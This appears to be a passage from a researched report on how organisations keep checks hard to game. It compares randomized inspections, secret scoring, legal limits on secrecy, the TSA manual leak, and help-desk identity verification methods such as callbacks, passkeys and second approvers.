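Several comparisons make weather and the working week unlikely explanations for the pollution gap between days on and off the EPA's monitoring calendar. Zou found no gap near stations that measured every day. In the areas surrounding 490 stations that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the stations operated and disappeared afterwards, even though the EPA kept publishing the same calendar. There was also no gap near stations that tracked other pollutants with no legal limit.

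The gap was much larger than average, at over 7%, when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the level had been far below it. A county that breaks the limits faces costly restrictions on its factories and can lose federal highway money. On monitored days, local governments were also about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so other cuts in pollution probably explain most of the gap.

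Zou's results suggest that a public check can still be hard to game if it happens often enough. At stations that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even half as large as the one at stations that measured one day in six. But Zou found a response at one-in-three stations far from any station measuring daily.

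The EPA judged that a random schedule, which would have kept the dates unpredictable, would cost too much to administer. In 1993 the agency also estimated that a station cost about $41,000 a year if it measured every day and $21,000 if it measured every sixth day.

Choosing monitoring dates at random would not stop local officials from switching off an air monitor when they expect bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for this and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A help desk that selects callers at random for a check has the same weakness if agents can skip the check.

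### Fish sellers who learned from inspections

More frequent checks can also teach people how to evade them. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2019) ran a randomized trial in Chile among vendors who illegally sold Pacific hake, an endangered fish. Inspectors visited some vendors on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, and the researchers also varied the frequency of visits. A separate campaign asked consumers not to buy the fish.

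Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak measured the results with mystery shoppers, who posed as customers and tracked the vendors daily. Inspectors' records would have been misleading because a vendor who successfully hid the fish would have appeared to obey the law.

Unpredictable inspections reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones. Frequent inspections were meant to stop vendors from moving their sales to other days or markets, but they backfired because the vendors learned faster and cheated more effectively. The consumer campaign achieved two thirds of the best inspection scheme's gains and was easier to run, so the government expanded the campaign instead.

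This seems to conflict with Zou's finding that more frequent monitoring nearly closed the pollution gap. The results may differ because of what people could learn from each check. Each visit by an inspector can show a vendor what the inspector overlooks, while an air filter collects particles the same way no matter how often a county has seen it used. A conversation with a help-desk agent is more like the inspection. If staff ask every caller the same weak questions more often, they also give attackers more chances to study those questions.

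### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested randomization directly in a campaign against drink-driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The trial covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Some stations always held their checkpoint on the road where the police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated theirs among the three best roads, on days the researchers had drawn at random in advance. A third group held no extra checkpoints, and in 925 nights of visits to its roads, observers saw only seven police checkpoints.

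During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 35% at the stations with rotating checkpoints (P < 0.003). Night-time deaths fell by 36%, but this estimate is less certain (P ≈ 0.08). The estimated reductions for fixed checkpoints were much smaller. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract lists smaller reductions for rotating checkpoints, 17% for accidents and 25% for deaths, but the main text gives these figures as the averages for both methods combined.

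A station without extra checkpoints had only about one night-time accident a month, so a 35% reduction means roughly one fewer every three months. The researchers also couldn't tell which accidents involved alcohol.

The number of drunk drivers caught helps explain the result. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer per night when they checked more often, which suggests that drivers had learned to take another road. There was no such drop at rotating checkpoints. The police also caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night at rotating checkpoints, even though these were on less promising roads. That difference could be due to chance.

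In a final round of checks, every station was meant to set up one checkpoint on its second-best road, where the stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked before. Stations that had used fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there than stations with no campaign, and stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63% fewer. If drivers had simply moved to the second-best road to avoid the fixed checkpoints, those stations should have caught more. Drivers who saw the fixed checkpoint may have assumed that the police were checking other roads too. Only about 60% of stations carried out this last check, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

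Rotation isn't always better. Banerjee and colleagues used the trial to model how drivers learn. For drivers who had hardly ever met a checkpoint, the best campaign in the model lasted about 100 days, so that they would come to believe the police were watching every road. If drivers had already known how the police operated, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, because the police would have needed only to show that a campaign had begun.

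### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Randomization can also do worse than a predictable check if it doesn't reflect how much the attacker values each target. Suppose one guard protects two entrances, and getting through the first is worth 3 to an attacker and the second is worth 1. If the guard always stands at the first entrance, the attacker is certain to gain 1 at the second. If the guard chooses by coin toss, the attacker can gain 1.5 on average by trying the first. If the guard spends three quarters of the time at the first entrance and one quarter at the second, the attacker gains only 0.75 on average at either.

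The guard can publish those odds without helping the attacker. Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program based on such games, to randomize vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The program takes into account that some targets matter more than others and that the police don't know what kind of attacker they face.

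In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the program as successfully deployed, but that doesn't show that it prevented attacks. Attacks on an airport are so rare that comparing counts from before and after August 2007 would reveal almost nothing, and one airport can't serve as its own control group. Calculations can show that ARMOR's schedules are better against the attacker in the model, as in the example with two entrances, but not that a real attacker watches the patrols, estimates the odds and gives up.

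ARMOR's users can override its schedule, which is sensible when a road is closed, for example. But frequent overrides could bring back a pattern. If officers keep dropping the early-morning checkpoint, anyone who watches for long enough will notice.

### What a help desk or fraud desk could vary

A help desk could vary which questions it asks, who reviews a request, or which requests get a second review. Each kind of variation works differently when an attacker can call again.

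Suppose an account has five security questions, and an attacker has found the answers to three. If the desk always asks the same two, the attacker needs to find only those. If it picks two at random, the attacker will know both 30% of the time. But if the desk picks again on every call, an attacker who calls four times has a 76% chance of getting through at least once. The desk can prevent this by keeping the same two questions until it has resolved the request, but a caller who fails then knows which answers to look for.

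Random questions are also harder on honest people. An account holder who has forgotten one of the five answers would fail 40% of the time. Whether someone is back at work within minutes or has to visit the office may depend on which pair of questions they get. The random requests in NIST's video checks avoid most of this problem because an honest person doesn't need to remember anything. They can still exclude people who can't easily move as asked, so staff need an alternative.

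Assigning reviewers at random helps against some attacks more than others. If a finance department assigns payments to approvers at random, a fraudster gains less from spending months befriending one manager. At a help desk with many agents, a caller can already get a new reviewer by calling again, as the DEF CON contestants did, so random assignment helps there only if the second agent can see that the first one refused.

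Random second reviews delay many honest people for each attack they stop. For example, a desk might approve 1,000 requests a week, five of them from impostors. If it reviews a random 10% and catches nine in ten of the impostors in that sample, it will stop about one attack every two weeks and delay about 220 honest people for each attack stopped. Even an hour's delay may be a serious problem for a locked-out nurse or someone trying to pay rent.

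A desk can catch more impostors by reviewing the riskiest requests, such as those that follow a change of phone number. But attackers can then learn which requests look risky, as the simulated terrorists did with airline profiling. If the desk also reviews a small random share of requests, any request may be reviewed, and managers can estimate how many impostors their risk criteria miss. Random selection is also fairer than letting agents choose whom to check, because accent or manner can't affect who is chosen.

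Staff also make more mistakes when a procedure varies. In Rajasthan, stations assigned three checkpoints a week carried out a smaller share of the planned checks than those assigned fewer. A help desk's software can make the random choice and show the agent what to do. The desk should also hide future draws from its staff, because a caller can predict the checks if an employee reads out the schedule over the phone.

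Managers could test whether staff follow the procedure by making unannounced calls themselves. A similar check worked in earlier trials with the Rajasthan police. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, found that only training and decoy visits had robust effects in their first experiment. Three other reforms failed after the police implemented them poorly.

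### Callers who learn faster than drivers

The Rajasthan results probably overstate how well randomization would deter a remote caller. Police there impounded drunk drivers' vehicles, and the drivers usually had to pay a fine of 2,000 rupees. A caller in another country may lose only a phone number, a penalty too small for random checks to deter anyone in the inspection game. Random checks can still stop the attempts they examine.

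Drivers also seem to have learned mostly from their own encounters. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in arrests in the days after each checkpoint, which would have suggested that news was spreading, and didn't find one. They couldn't rule out that people talked to one another. An AI system that pools the results of all its calls might notice in a few hours a pattern that takes drivers weeks to notice, but nobody has tested this on real desks.

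The lasting effect of the checkpoints also depended on drivers learning slowly. Accidents stayed lower for at least 90 days after the campaign, partly because drivers couldn't be sure it had ended. An organisation that tightens its checks for a month after an attack can't count on the same benefit if callers can find out whether the checks are still in place by calling again.

The Kenyan method of measuring what is easy to fake should be more useful, but the measurements may not stay accurate for long. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule could perform much worse than expected if it relies on wrong assumptions about how people respond. If a fraud desk gave weight to detailed written explanations because few fraudsters bothered to write them, it would have to reconsider once a model could write hundreds.

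All of these methods reduce the number of checks when checking every time is impractical. A prompt to a registered phone takes the desk almost no effort, so the desk can send one for every reset instead of only to a random sample of callers. This would be like running air monitors every day, and Zou found no pollution gap where monitors did that.

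## Secrecy, and checks that hold when the procedure is known

A prompt to a registered phone works only for people who still have the phone, and many gatekeepers have to judge answers or paperwork instead. Some organisations protect these judgements by publishing the steps of the check but keeping secret how they score submissions.

### Public steps and secret scores

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this when it chooses tax returns to audit. The IRS's *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023), a public chapter of its staff manual, explains that a computer scores returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF). A higher score generally means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. Each year, headquarters sets a cutoff score for each class of return, and local offices should normally order only returns above it. The chapter also lists which returns the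 computer doesn't score, such as those of corporations with assets of $10 million or more. But the formulas are confidential, and staff should not disclose a return's score.

Congress protected this secrecy by statute. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recalled in a later opinion that it had upheld an order to release government tapes of tax data. The Supreme Court put that order on hold, and Congress then changed the law. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the government can withhold its standards for choosing audits if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. In an internal email released by the IRS (2019), an agency lawyer advised that the IRS could withhold an individual return's score on the same ground.

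The formula is hard to discover by trial and error because taxpayers get so little feedback. The IRS audited 0.54% of returns for tax year 2014, according to *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. Someone who files one return a year and isn't audited learns almost nothing about the formula. A tax-preparation firm with 10,000 ordinary clients would see about 54 audits a year and might begin to notice a pattern.

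GitLab, a company whose software stores programmers' code, publishes much of its staff handbook. GitLab's *2FA Removal* tells support staff what to do when customers can no longer complete two-factor authentication (2FA), the second step of logging in. Software first checks the customer's email address, group membership and subscription. The customer then answers questions about the account, and an employee scores the answers. If the score is high enough, a colleague reviews the decision before anyone removes 2FA. Staff are not allowed to tell people which answers were wrong, because "That is how social engineering works!" GitLab also keeps the scoring tool's criteria internal.

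The scoring system dates from 2018, when GitLab stopped accepting government identity documents. Kozloff (2018), in *This is what happens if you lose access to your 2FA GitLab.com*, wrote that GitLab made the change because many users didn't have their real name on their account and support staff couldn't tell a genuine licence from a forgery. Under the new system, staff put each account into one of four classes according to how sensitive its data was, and each class required a minimum score. The support agent chose the questions, which could differ between requests.

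GitLab has made some of the secret public. Kozloff's post linked to a public discussion of the first version of the four classes, though the company now marks its classification table as internal. The public handbook also includes a sample request for a fuller answer, which reveals the subject of one question. Neither detail gives an attacker the correct answers, but both show how hard it is to describe a check publicly without disclosing some of the secret part.

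### Laws that protect secrecy and laws that limit it

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency that wants to withhold a procedure needs a legal reason. For law-enforcement records, it can use Exemption 7(E). The first clause covers techniques and procedures for investigations and prosecutions. The second covers guidelines for investigations and prosecutions, if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

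Courts disagree about whether an agency must show this risk for techniques as well as guidelines. The Department of Justice says in its guide to the exemption that most courts have applied the risk test to both, but that the appeals courts for the Second and Ninth Circuits protect techniques without it. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. has called the test a "relatively low bar", because the agency need only explain logically how disclosure might help someone get around the law.

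Agencies ordinarily can't use the exemption to hide techniques that the public already knows well. Courts have refused to protect wiretaps and pretext phone calls for this reason, though an agency may still withhold unfamiliar details of how it uses a familiar technique. One court ruled that the federal prison service couldn't withhold the tactics its staff had used during a riot, because inmates had seen them. By the same reasoning, a check's questions aren't much of a secret if every applicant hears them.

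The exemption wouldn't normally cover an IT help desk, whose records have nothing to do with law enforcement, and private companies don't have to answer these requests. *Whose Line Is It Anyway* (2021), a law-journal note, argues that agencies should have to show a risk before withholding techniques too. It warns that withholding them too freely could lead to "a culture of secrecy and abuse".

European law favours disclosure more strongly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish their moderation policies and procedures, including how they use algorithms and human reviewers. The text must be machine-readable, which also makes it easy for an AI model to use. When a platform removes a post, it must normally tell the user why and which rule it applied. This duty does not cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so spammers have no right to an explanation for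 each removed post.

Credit scoring raises a sharper conflict, because a lender's formula may be a trade secret. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and claimed that its trade secrets excused it from saying more.

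The court ruled that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might satisfy this right by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets prevail.

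An explanation of this kind can help people game the rule. An applicant who is told that a slightly longer employment history would have changed the result learns something about the threshold, and a fraudster with many identities could collect many such explanations. But the fraudster has to submit an application to get each one, and the ruling does not cover decisions that a human analyst really makes. Letting a regulator see a secret rule is also a way to check it without publishing it.

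### The airport manual that stayed online for nine months

On 3 March 2009, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for passenger screening at US airports, posted one of its screening manuals on a public website to invite bids for the screening work at seven airports in Montana. Earlier bidders had signed nondisclosure agreements before seeing the manual, but TSA officials had concluded that the way the agency collected bidders' personal details violated their privacy rights. The agency therefore published a version with black boxes over the sensitive passages, but the text was still in the file and readers could recover it. The file stayed online until 6 December.

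*TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010), a report by the Office of Inspector General at DHS, the department that oversees the TSA, found that staff had missed several chances to prevent the leak. Several specialists agreed on which passages to hide, but one person prepared the file and no colleague checked it. Following the written instructions produced two versions that looked identical, but only one was secure. A week after publication, staff noticed that the page headers still marked the document as sensitive. The office in charge of sensitive information said that no harm had been done, blacked out the headers and returned a file with the same security flaw.

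Copies of the manual stayed online after the file was removed. The Federation of American Scientists' *TSA Cannot Order Sites to Take Down Sensitive Manual* reports that several other websites had reposted it, and that the agency's acting head, Gale Rossides, told Congress she had no authority to make them delete it. She also refused to give Congress a printed copy of the newest manual, in case that leaked too.

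The TSA played down the damage. *Update on Standard Operating Procedures* (Blogger Bob, 2009), a post on the agency's blog, said that this was not the manual screeners used every day and that procedures remained strong. According to Security Magazine's *TSA Security Breach*, the agency claimed it had never implemented this version, dated May 2008, and had since revised it six times. But the Inspector General gives an implementation date of 30 June 2008. TSA staff had also compared the file with the current manual in February 2009 and judged the changes insignificant, but Rossides said in December that very significant changes had made it obsolete. Both statements could be true if the important changes came after February, but then the leaked text was close to current when it first appeared.

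None of these accounts mentions anyone who used the manual to get past a screener. The episode is therefore good evidence that a secret procedure can leak without anyone noticing for months, but it is little help in estimating how much an attacker would have gained from this manual.

### Other ways a secret gets out

Staff also take secrets with them when they leave. Suppose a help desk employs 100 agents and 30 of them leave each year. After five years, 150 former agents know how the desk used to work, which is more than work there now. The desk can cancel their passwords on their last day, but they will still know which answers it accepted.

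An attacker can also learn by probing, as Scattered Spider's callers did. If refusals reveal which details were wrong, an attacker can correct stolen data one piece at a time until it no longer looks suspicious. Temoshok and colleagues call this data washing and require identity-proofing providers to guard against it. GitLab's ban on hints serves the same purpose.

Deleting a web page does not remove its text from an AI model that has already trained on it. The developer can leave the page out of the next model's training data or train the current model not to repeat it. But if the model is open-weight, meaning people can download it and run it on their own computers, no one can recall the copies already downloaded. A manual that many websites have copied is also more likely to end up in training data. A model's version of the manual may be wrong or out of date, though, so an attacker would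 still prefer a current copy.

After a leak, GitLab can replace a question or raise a minimum score, but the TSA would have had to teach new procedures to screeners across the country.

### What secrecy costs

Secret scoring makes it hard for honest people to correct mistakes. A GitLab customer who misremembers a date learns that the answers were insufficient, but not which one to check. In CK's case, the referring Austrian court found that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested she was creditworthy, although the profile used against her indicated the opposite. An applicant who can't see how the company reached its decision has little chance of discovering such a contradiction.

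Mistakes that affect whole groups are even harder for outsiders to see. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't know anyone's race when it chooses audits. To find this, they needed access to more than 148 million anonymised tax returns and about 780,000 audits. They estimated each person's race from their name and neighbourhood, and tested the method on North Carolina voter records, as SIEPR describes.

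The study covers audits that the IRS selected in several ways, so it doesn't show that the secret DIF formula caused the disparity. Publishing the formula might not have revealed the disparity, which showed up only in the results. Organisations that keep their scoring secret could still let independent researchers examine who passes and who fails, as the IRS did here.

The leaked airport manual exposed another practice that outsiders might have wanted to challenge. Travelers United's *TSA discloses discriminatory and improperly withheld procedures* argues that the manual singled out people from certain countries for extra searches, even though the TSA said it didn't discriminate by national origin. The group also argues that publishing this would not help terrorists, because people from those countries already knew that screeners kept selecting them. This is an advocacy group's reading, but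 its second argument matches the court's reasoning about the prison riot.

### Identity checks that no longer rely on questions

NIST forbids using knowledge-based verification to verify identity, and Temoshok and colleagues allow several other methods instead. An applicant can return a code sent to a validated phone or address, log in to an existing account such as one at a bank, or report the amount of a tiny payment made to that account. A staff member or a computer can also compare the applicant's face with the photo on an identity document.

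GitLab's questions don't meet this standard. They ask about activity on the account instead of personal history, which makes them harder to answer from a stolen database. But GitLab's *Account Ownership Verification* lets staff suggest that people who fail ask their colleagues for help with some of the questions, and a dishonest colleague may know those answers too. NIST's rules don't bind GitLab, however, and many make little sense for a company whose customers may never have given it their real names.

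### Calling a number already on file

A callback protects an account even when the caller has read the procedure, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The agent dials the number in the organisation's own records, not one supplied by the caller, a recent email or the phone's display. The agent then describes the request to the person who answers and asks whether they made it.

To pass, an attacker has to control the number on file, change the record beforehand, or persuade the real account holder to approve the request. The agent could also skip the call if the software allows a reset without one.

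SIM swaps are the best-documented way to take control of a phone number. A callback to a mobile phone is therefore only as reliable as the carrier's help desk, and the 2019 audit of American carriers found serious weaknesses there. NIST's guideline on logging in restricts the use of the telephone network for login codes and advises organisations to look for signs of a recent SIM change, a new device or a transfer to another carrier before sending one. Temoshok and colleagues recommend similar checks for identity proofing, and also recommend checking how long the phone account has existed.

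A help desk could check the same signals before making a callback, if the carrier provides them. They would catch some SIM swaps, but would also delay honest people who have just bought a new phone. Calling an office landline avoids the risk of a SIM swap, provided that the account holder still uses that line and nobody has forwarded its calls.

Changing the number on file needs as much protection as the reset itself. Otherwise, an attacker can get a desk with weak checks to update the number, and a careful agent who later calls the number on file will reach the attacker. NIST treats a change of registered number as adding a new means of logging in, so the person must follow the procedure for adding one. A desk can also notify the old number and refuse resets for a few days after the change, much as American card issuers must take extra care after a change of address.

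### Logins that don't work on a copied page

Callbacks and codes can fail even when the procedure is secret, because a person can pass on what they receive, as an Odido employee did with a verification code. For this reason, NIST does not count one-time codes or prompts to a separate device as phishing-resistant.

NIST has also stopped accepting prompts that ask people only to compare two codes and press a button. Attackers can send one prompt after another until the account holder approves one to make them stop. The account holder must now copy a code from one device to the other, which is harder to do by accident. Likewise, a help-desk caller should have to give the agent a code from the registered device. Even then, an attacker could phone the account holder during the call and persuade them to read the code aloud.

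Security keys and passkeys replace the code with a digital signature. When someone sets one up for a website, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in the person's encrypted cloud storage. At each login, the website sends a new random number, and the browser tells the device which web address the request came from. The device signs the number with the private key for that address, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

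A copy of the login page has a different address, so the device has no matching key to use. An employee who is fooled has nothing to type in or read out, and knowing how the system works doesn't help the attacker. NIST accepts this type of login as phishing-resistant if it meets certain other conditions.

An attacker would still need the device and usually its PIN or the owner's fingerprint. But malicious software on the victim's computer could take over a session after the victim logs in. Storing the keys in the cloud makes a lost device easier to replace, but someone who takes over the storage account might obtain the keys. NIST allows keys that people can copy between devices, except at its highest level of security.

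The easiest way around a strong login is often through the help desk. People who still have a working passkey seldom ask for a reset, so requests come mainly from people who have lost theirs and from attackers pretending they have. Stronger logins therefore make the recovery procedure a more attractive target.

### Confirmation in person or by a manager

Requiring employees to come to the desk in person stops an attacker who works only by phone or computer. The attacker would have to send someone who looks like the employee and has a convincing identity document, and that person would risk arrest. The requirement also prevents one attacker from trying hundreds of desks in a day. The check fails if staff can't recognise forged documents, as GitLab's couldn't, and it is impractical for employees who live far from the office.

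A manager can confirm a request remotely. The agent finds the manager in the staff directory and contacts them through a channel the requester didn't suggest. The manager then speaks to the employee and approves or refuses the request. An attacker has to deceive the manager too, or take over the manager's account. The check adds no security if the manager approves requests without contacting anyone.

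GitLab offers its large customers a version of this check. The customer names its approvers in advance, and GitLab's support staff notify them in a shared workspace. The approvers must contact the employee who asked for help, verify that the request is genuine and record their decision. If nobody answers within 24 hours, GitLab asks its ordinary questions instead. This keeps an honest employee from waiting indefinitely for an approver who is away, but it also means that an attacker faces only the weaker check when no approver responds.

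For some requests, GitLab asks the owner of a customer's group to vouch for a colleague. Support staff make up a piece of text, ask the owner to save it in a note on GitLab, and then check that the note came from the owner's account. The method is public, but an outsider can't predict the text or post it from the owner's account. The check fails if an attacker has taken over that account or persuades the owner to help.

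### A second approver with separate information

A second approver helps most when the two approvers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly approves 20% of illegitimate requests. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve only 4%. If they rely on the same forged invoices and make exactly the same mistakes, they will both approve 20%.

GitLab's peer reviewers repeat the check using the same answers their colleague has already scored. This can catch carelessness or an employee doing someone a favour, but correct stolen answers will convince both people. GitLab asks for better evidence when the owner of a customer's group needs help with their own account. Under the procedure in its public table, a different owner must provide a PIN, so the attacker needs access to the second owner's account or has to persuade that owner to generate and share a PIN.

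An approver may also add authority without independently checking the request. GitLab's *Making Changes and Taking Actions on a user's behalf* requires support agents to get a manager's approval before they change the main email address of certain business users. The manager may catch an impostor by checking the request against separate records, but will probably agree with the support agent after reading only that agent's summary.

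The airport manual passed through several offices without anyone doing a separate check. The TSA's contracting and screening offices both believed that the sensitive-information office had secured the file. The DHS Office of Inspector General recommended that someone other than the person who redacts a document search the finished file for words that should be hidden. This works because the second person tests the file directly and doesn't have to trust the first.

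A finance department can apply the same idea to payments. One employee reviews the invoice, and another takes the supplier's bank details from the original contract or calls a number already on file. The attacker must then corrupt both sources. A small company may struggle to find a second person. The method also fails if the invoice, the contract and the phone number all came from one hacked mailbox.

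### When honest people have lost the device

Honest people who have lost their phone or security key can't pass a check that depends on it, so the help desk has to offer another route, which attackers can also choose. Suppose a callback lets through 1% of impostors, but people who say they have lost their phone can instead answer questions that let through 30%. An attacker who claims to have lost the phone then has a 30% chance of getting through, even if the callback is improved to stop every impostor.

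One solution is to reduce the number of people who need the second route. NIST recommends encouraging people to keep at least two separate means of logging in. Suppose 2% of people are without their phone on a given day and 2% are without their spare key. If the two losses were independent, only 0.04% would lack both, or four people in 10,000 instead of 200. The real number would be higher, because people often lose both when their bag is stolen.

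A desk can also send a warning to every address and phone number on file, then wait three days before it resets the account. This gives the real account holder time to object, but an honest person stays locked out for three days, and someone on holiday may miss the warning. If the delay would do serious harm, the desk can offer an in-person check.

The strictest option is to refuse recovery altogether. Since August 2020, GitLab's support staff have not restored access for users of its free service who lose their second login step and can't recover it themselves. Attackers therefore can't talk staff into a reset, but an honest user may lose the account permanently. A code-storage company can impose this on customers who pay nothing, but a bank or an employer can't reasonably lock people out forever.

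### Secrecy, randomization and public checks compared

For password resets, a strong login and an equally strong recovery route help an organisation more than keeping its questions secret. Secrecy is easier to justify at a fraud desk or tax agency, where staff have to judge information that applicants can change and that no registered device can verify. The last column of the table rates the evidence that each method stops attackers, including evidence from settings other than help desks.

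| Method | What it protects | How long protection lasts | Cost to honest users | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scoring | Weights, cutoffs and questions | Until a leak or repeated attempts reveal them; longer if attackers get little feedback | They can't easily find or correct errors | Moderate: hiding the rule reduced gaming in the Kenyan experiment |
| Random checks | Which request staff will examine | As long as the selection stays unpredictable, though attackers can keep trying | Delays for the people selected | Moderate: field trials with drivers and fish sellers |
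| Callback to a number on file | Accounts whose phone the attacker doesn't control | Until a SIM swap or a false change to the record | A short wait, or a lockout if the phone is lost | Limited: clear reasoning, but the SIM-swap audit shows a serious weakness |
| Phishing-resistant login | The login, even if a caller deceives the user | Until an attacker gets the device, its stored keys or a reset | Setting up a device and a spare | Strong against copied pages because of the design; it doesn't protect resets |
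| In-person or manager confirmation | Requests from remote strangers | As long as staff check documents or contact the employee | Travel or waiting | Limited: mostly reasoning from how the check works |
| Second approver with separate information | Decisions that one deceived person could make | As long as the two sources remain separate | Delay and extra staff time | Limited: reasoning, and failures where nobody made a separate check |
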